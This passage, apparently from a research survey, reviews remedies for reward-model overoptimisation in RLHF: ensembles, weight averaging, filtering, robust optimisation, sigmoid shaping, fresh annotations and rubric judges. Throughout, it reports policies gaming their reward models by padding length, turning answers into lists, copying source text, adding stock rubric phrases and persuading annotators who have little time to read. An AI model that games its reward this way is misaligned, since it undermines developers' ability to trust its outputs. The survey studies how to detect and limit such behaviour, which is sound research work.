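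Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They built ensembles of five reward models, starting either from one pretrained language model or from five separately pretrained copies. With best-of-n sampling on summaries, a single reward model achieved an 85.3% win rate over the starting policy. The ensemble from one copy raised this to 87.3%, and the ensemble from separate copies raised it to 90%.

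They attribute the difference to what a model learns in pretraining. Fine-tuning on comparisons mostly reuses the features learned there. The comparisons provide little information about unusual responses, so the scores for those responses depend on the pretrained features. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy share these features and tend to make the same mistakes.

Separate pretraining did not remove every shared mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues ran PPO against the more diverse ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty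 near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble reduces independent errors but not the bias its models share. Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, half of which is common to all the models. With $k$ models, the variance of the average error is $0.5 + 0.5/k$. Five models reduce it to 0.6, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. Coste and colleagues likewise found little difference between ensembles of four and five.

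### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five also takes five times as much computation to score a response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models into one network. The models must start from the same pretrained model, because otherwise their weights differ too much to average.

In a simplified theory, Ramé and colleagues suppose that a share $p$ of training runs learn to use some feature of the text. Averaging the runs' scores gives that feature influence proportional to $p$, while averaging their network weights gives it influence proportional to $p^2$. A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts 4.5 times as much as one that 20% learn in an ordinary ensemble, and about 20 times as much in the averaged network. Weight averaging therefore suppresses the quirks of individual runs, including mistaken annotations that a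 run has memorised. By the same formula, a shortcut that every run learns keeps its full influence.

Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using REINFORCE instead of PPO. The policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The large language model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the training data, so the test could not detect errors in its judgments. Quality still fell eventually. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the fall but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate.

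### Filtering out doubtful scores

A reward model may be more reliable for some responses than for others. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model's high and low scores for programs predicted correctness more consistently than its middling scores. Their method samples several responses to each prompt and passes only some to PPO, such as those with the highest and lowest scores.

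To choose a filter, they grouped responses with similar rewards and measured how much of the variation in actual correctness the reward explained ($R^2$). For the starting policy, $R^2$ was 0.886 with no filter, 0.952 with the best and worst responses, and 0.454 with the best response alone. The comparison is partly a statistical artefact, because picking extremes raises $R^2$ even if the reward is no more accurate there. For example, if errors have a variance of 1 everywhere, $R^2$ is 0.5 when the part of correctness predicted by the reward also has a variance of 1, but 0.9 when that variance is 9.

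The method did improve programs, which can be checked with test cases instead of a human or AI judge. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 7.9% on HumanEval and 0.7% on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and 10.0% on harder problems from LeetCode contests. But the filter keeps the response that the reward model scores highest, even if the reward model overrates it.

### Planning for the worst case

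Another way to allow for errors is to choose a policy that performs acceptably even if the scores are somewhat wrong. Standard distributionally robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. Suppose a reward model scores two responses 1.0 and 0.8, and its errors could total 0.5. The worst error lowers the score of whichever response the policy produces more often, so the safest policy produces each half the time, despite the evidence that the first is better.

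Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the true rewards. In the example, the even split could fall short by 0.35. Writing the first response 70% of the time limits the shortfall to 0.21, so this method still favours the response with the higher score. In practice, it adds a bonus to GRPO for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom writes.

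In their simulation, gold reward peaked at 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with standard robust optimisation. Standard robust optimisation was so cautious that it did worse than PPO and GRPO, which ignore the problem. The regret method can also be too cautious. As the allowed error grows, its solution approaches a policy that writes every possible response equally often, and almost all of those responses are nonsense. Setting the allowed error requires an estimate of how wrong the reward model might be, which is hardest to make for the unfamiliar responses that matter most.

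### Capping high scores

Reward shaping changes the scores before PPO uses them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a response from the reference model and apply the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

The shaped reward is the reward model's predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response to the reference one. Raising the score from 0 to 1 above the reference increases this reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 above adds only about 0.01. Extreme scores therefore add little to the reward, and the value network no longer has to predict very large rewards.

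Fu and colleagues compared this with other remedies by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through the prompts. Another language model judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for response length.

| Method | Win rate over the starting model | Average response length (starting model: 899) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
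| ODIN, a reward model designed to ignore length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Weight averaging (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid shaping | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The differences are very large because several policies had collapsed by the end of training. Stopping earlier would have made them much smaller, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that shaping has a limited effect on a run's best checkpoint. Shaping mainly helps by lengthening the period in which it is safe to stop. Clipping may have failed because its upper limit rises with the running mean.

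The ODIN policy wrote the longest responses, even though its reward model was meant to ignore length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting one bias shifts optimisation towards others. A result from one small model is weak evidence about ODIN, but anyone correcting for one shortcut clearly needs to test for the others.

Shaping also helped PPO on two other models, but made little difference on Qwen3-4B, where plain PPO didn't collapse. It helped less with GRPO, which has no value network, so part of the benefit probably comes from steadier value estimates rather than fewer reward errors. Two authors checked 200 comparisons from the runs with shaping and preferred the policy's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. They did not compare the policy with one trained by plain PPO.

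Shaping slows the exploitation of a reward model's errors but doesn't correct them. The sigmoid preserves the order of responses to the same prompt, so best-of-n would still pick an overrated response. The cap also doesn't protect a policy that reaches the optimum, because at the KL weight of 0.005 used in these experiments, an extra 0.01 of shaped reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.

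Zhang and colleagues trust the highest scores, while Fu and colleagues treat them as suspect. Both could be right about their own tasks, because high-scoring programs were more often correct, even late in training, whereas chatbot replies may score highly only because they are long. A developer would need to check some top-scoring responses before choosing between the two approaches.

### Annotating the current policy's responses

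Unlike these methods, fresh annotations add new information about what people want. As the policy changes, annotators compare its latest responses, and developers retrain the reward model on the results. If the policy has learned to write padded answers, annotators can reject them.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers updated the reward model and policy with fresh annotations roughly once a week. They showed annotators several snapshots of the policy at once to keep the responses varied. Annotators preferred the resulting policy to an earlier one trained on a fixed dataset, but the newer policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A further comparison, meant to control for those differences, also favoured the policy trained on a mixture that included newer data. This is the best evidence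 from human judgments that fresh annotations help, although it doesn't show how long the benefit would last.

Meta followed a similar process for its chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five versions, each trained as new batches of annotations improved the reward models. Each round also added more prompts, so the sequence can't show how much of the improvement came from annotating the newest model's responses.

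In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) asked whether repeated rounds of RLHF end overoptimisation or postpone it. They ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the annotator. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, but that also gave it four times as much data. Using only the latest round's comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even without more data, and more data helped further.

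The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the proxy and gold scores moved closer together as the policy approached the newly annotated responses, then diverged again as it moved beyond them. Each round seems to have widened the range of responses that the reward model could score reliably, but that range remained limited. The policy and reward models were very small, though, and four rounds are too few to show whether more rounds would keep widening it.

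Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had overoptimised usually failed to recover, even with a new reward model. Its responses had become less varied, which left PPO with fewer alternatives to reinforce.

Fresh annotations also depend on annotators noticing errors. If a policy has learned to persuade people who have only three minutes to read, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, new annotators working under the same conditions will reward its persuasive errors again.

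### Better data

Developers can improve the comparisons they already have instead of annotating new responses. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and trained reward models on 26 million selected from them.

Liu and colleagues began with a small set of pairs that people checked carefully, using search engines to verify facts and running code to see whether it worked. They then trained a reward model, tested it on these pairs, and used the results to decide how many similar pairs to retrieve from the larger collection. For each pair the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar ones. For a pair it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, with four at 0.6 and one at 0.9. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the researchers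 used the reward models to filter the remaining millions of pairs with no further human work.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. A 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 70.9%, about the same as GPT-4o. On a benchmark of real users' preferences, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% and the earlier one 64.2%. All the new models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the data accounted for much of what had looked like a limit of the method.

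Those benchmarks use fixed responses, so they don't measure whether the improvement lasts through a long PPO run. The automatic filter also favours pairs on which the models agree, so it could keep labels that the models all get wrong and discard sincere minority preferences. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 open models on RewardBench had the same base model or very similar training data, so an ensemble of public reward models may be much less diverse than it looks.

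### Judges that reason or apply written criteria

A reward model that writes out its reasoning can check a calculation or compare two answers point by point before giving a verdict. In results compiled by Liu and colleagues, these reasoning judges did well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. One with 32 billion parameters scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style bias, slightly above the 82.6% of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Another, J1-Llama-70B, scored only 60.0% on the difficult pairs of JudgeBench, where the Skywork model scored 73.4%.

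Taking the majority verdict from 32 of J1-Llama-70B's judgements raised its score from 66.3% to 67.0% on users' preferences, and from 72.9% to 73.7% on questions with correct answers. If its mistakes had been mostly random, voting should have removed many more.

Optimisation can expose weaknesses that these scores don't reveal, as it did in Lai and colleagues' experiments when a policy trained against a reasoning judge collapsed. Their results suggest that reasoning helps only when the judge's verdict depends on valid reasons, but there is still little evidence on this from long runs.

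Written criteria, often called rubrics, divide a judgement into parts. A rubric for a medical question might award one point each for naming the likely cause, admitting uncertainty and saying when to see a doctor. This makes the standard explicit and reduces annotators' guesswork. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that applies rubrics to the steps of mathematical solutions, because rewarding only the final answer can reinforce invalid reasoning. But a policy could earn all three medical points by adding stock phrases to bad advice, and a response earns nothing for merits the rubric's writer forgot to include. It is still unclear whether policies trained on rubrics for open-ended requests keep improving under strong optimisation.

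### Repair or postponement

People judged very few of the policies in these experiments.

| Judge of the trained policies | Studies | What the judge could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | Coste and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues; Wang, Liu and Blanchet | Differences between the gold reward and human judgement |
| Larger reward model or another language model | Eisenstein and colleagues; Ramé and colleagues; Fu and colleagues, with a small human check | Biases common to language models |
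| Automatic checks of code and mathematics | Zhang and colleagues | Anything beyond a correct result |
| Annotators | Anthropic's iterated training | Errors that annotators overlook |

The choice of judge can change how much overoptimisation a study finds. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a reward model trained on the same preference data and a language model not trained on those data, and found more overoptimisation with the language model.

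To show that repeated annotation is a lasting fix, researchers would have to push policies well beyond the annotated responses. After several rounds of annotation, they would run the frozen-reward-model test proposed earlier, but train the new policies to several times the largest KL divergence in the annotated data. If the fix is lasting, human-judged quality should level off without later declining, and the reward model should still predict people's choices between responses from late in training. If quality instead peaks at a KL divergence of 20 nats after one round, 40 after two and 50 after three, each round has only postponed the decline.

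A second group of annotators would spend the same effort on responses from the original policy, to separate the benefit of fresh responses from the benefit of more data. The law of Aouad and colleagues suggests that more data alone would bring steadily smaller gains. Starting some of the new policies from a different base model would make the test stricter, because those policies would probably exploit different weaknesses in the reward model.
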